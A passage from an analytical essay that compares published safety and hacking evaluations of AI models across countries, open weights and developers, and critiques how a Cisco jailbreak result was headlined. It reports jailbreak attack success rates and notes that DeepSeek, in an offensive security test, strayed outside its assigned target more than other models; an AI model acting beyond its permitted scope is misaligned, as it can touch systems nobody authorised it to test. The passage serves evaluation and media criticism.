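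The cost figures also need careful reading because they leave out several parts of a full scan, and A Security used official prices for GLM-5.3 but recorded spending for the other models. DeepSeek's cost advantage over the cheapest closed model is about twelve to one, large enough to remain even if the figures are somewhat wrong. But DeepSeek went outside its assigned lead more often than any other model. A Security considers this unimportant to an attacker but a problem for a defender, whose agent might touch systems it has no permission to test.

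ProjectDiscovery's *Watching Agents Work*, another vendor comparison of models on offensive security tasks, ranked Kimi K3 strongest. The closed models in the comparison were all Anthropic's, up to Opus 4.8.

Officials and journalists have drawn opposite conclusions from how well AI models hack. In 2025, NIST listed DeepSeek's weaker results on cyber tasks among its shortcomings. In 2026, the House chairmen treated Zhipu's strong results as a threat. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) presented K3's low score in the British and American government test as a challenge to "Washington's brewing anxiety". Both readings are defensible, because low skill makes a model less useful as a product but also less dangerous as a possible weapon. A reader should still ask whether the same writer would have criticised the opposite result.

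The contrast between cautious American companies and reckless Chinese ones has exceptions. Axios wrote that Chinese labs were forging ahead while some American ones slowed down over security risks, but the same article reported that Z.ai, a Chinese company, had decided to restrict early access to GLM-5.3.

### Country, openness or developer

Cisco's chart for R1 compares attack success rates for one Chinese open-weight model (R1), one American open-weight model (Llama) and four American closed models. Llama's rate is four points from R1's and between 10 and 70 points from those of the closed models. Openness may therefore matter more than nationality, but neither explains the 60-point gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview, which are closed models from the same American company.

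Many comparisons can't separate the effect of a model's country of origin from the effect of open weights. In both A Security's test and ProjectDiscovery's, every open model was Chinese and every closed one was American. CAISI's 2025 evaluation is better on this point because it included gpt-oss, an American open-weight model. TechRepublic gives a range of 5% to 12% for the American models under jailbreaks. If that range covers all four American models, gpt-oss did about as well as the closed ones, and openness can't explain DeepSeek's 94%. But every Chinese model in the evaluation came from DeepSeek, so the evaluation can't show whether that result is typical of Chinese models.

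Separating the three explanations takes three comparisons:

| Explanation | Comparison needed | Closest existing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Country | open-weight models from several Chinese and several American developers, run from the weights without filters | Cisco's conversation tests of 2025 |
| Openness | open and closed models from the same developer, of similar age and ability, with any service filter accounted for | CAISI's test of gpt-oss and GPT-5, without separate published rates |
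| Developer | open-weight models from different developers in the same country | Cisco's conversation tests again |

In Cisco's tests using conversations, the three Chinese models had an average attack success rate of 71% and the four American ones 52%. This difference could easily be due to chance. Randomly reassigning the country labels among the seven models would give the three labelled Chinese an average of at least 71% one time in five. Without Google's very small Gemma, the American average rises to 60%. On single prompts, the Chinese models averaged 13% and the American ones 11%.

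The differences between developers are larger. Meta's rate in the conversations was 47 points above OpenAI's, and Alibaba's was 38 points above Zhipu's. Chang and colleagues attribute the results to each developer's priorities. They point out that Meta expects the companies using Llama to tailor its safety, and that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not acknowledge safety or security in their technical reports. All three had rates of about 80% or more. The explanation is plausible, though a company's report is only indirect evidence of how it trains its models.

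A model's openness matters more than its country of origin for what happens after release, although Murphy and colleagues also removed the guardrails of closed American models that customers can fine-tune. UK AISI measures how far "open weight" models trail the best closed ones, without sorting them by country.

The published tests give the most support for safety differences between developers, and even between models from the same developer. There may also be a gap between countries, but nobody has yet tested enough developers under the same conditions to show it.

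### Rewriting a headline

Capacity Media reported Cisco's result under the headline "DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals". The number behind it is correct, but the headline turns one kind of test into "all safety tests" and leaves out both the attack and the other models. A fairer version would follow these rules:

- Name the model. DeepSeek is a company with many models and a hosted service.
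- Mention the attack. Readers will otherwise assume that the model answers plain requests.
- Give the count if the sample is small.
- Include the closest comparison, even if it makes the story less dramatic.
- Name the tester, and put its commercial or political interest in the first paragraph.
- Leave out causes that nobody tested.
- Mention a country only if the test compared countries.

Applied to Cisco's result, they give:

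> Automated attack jailbreaks DeepSeek-R1 on 50 of 50 harmful requests, Meta's Llama on 48, Cisco reports

The first paragraph could then explain that Cisco sells AI security software, that the same attack worked on between 13 and 43 of the requests for four closed models, and that Cisco did not say how many attempts it allowed. The new headline is four words longer than the original.
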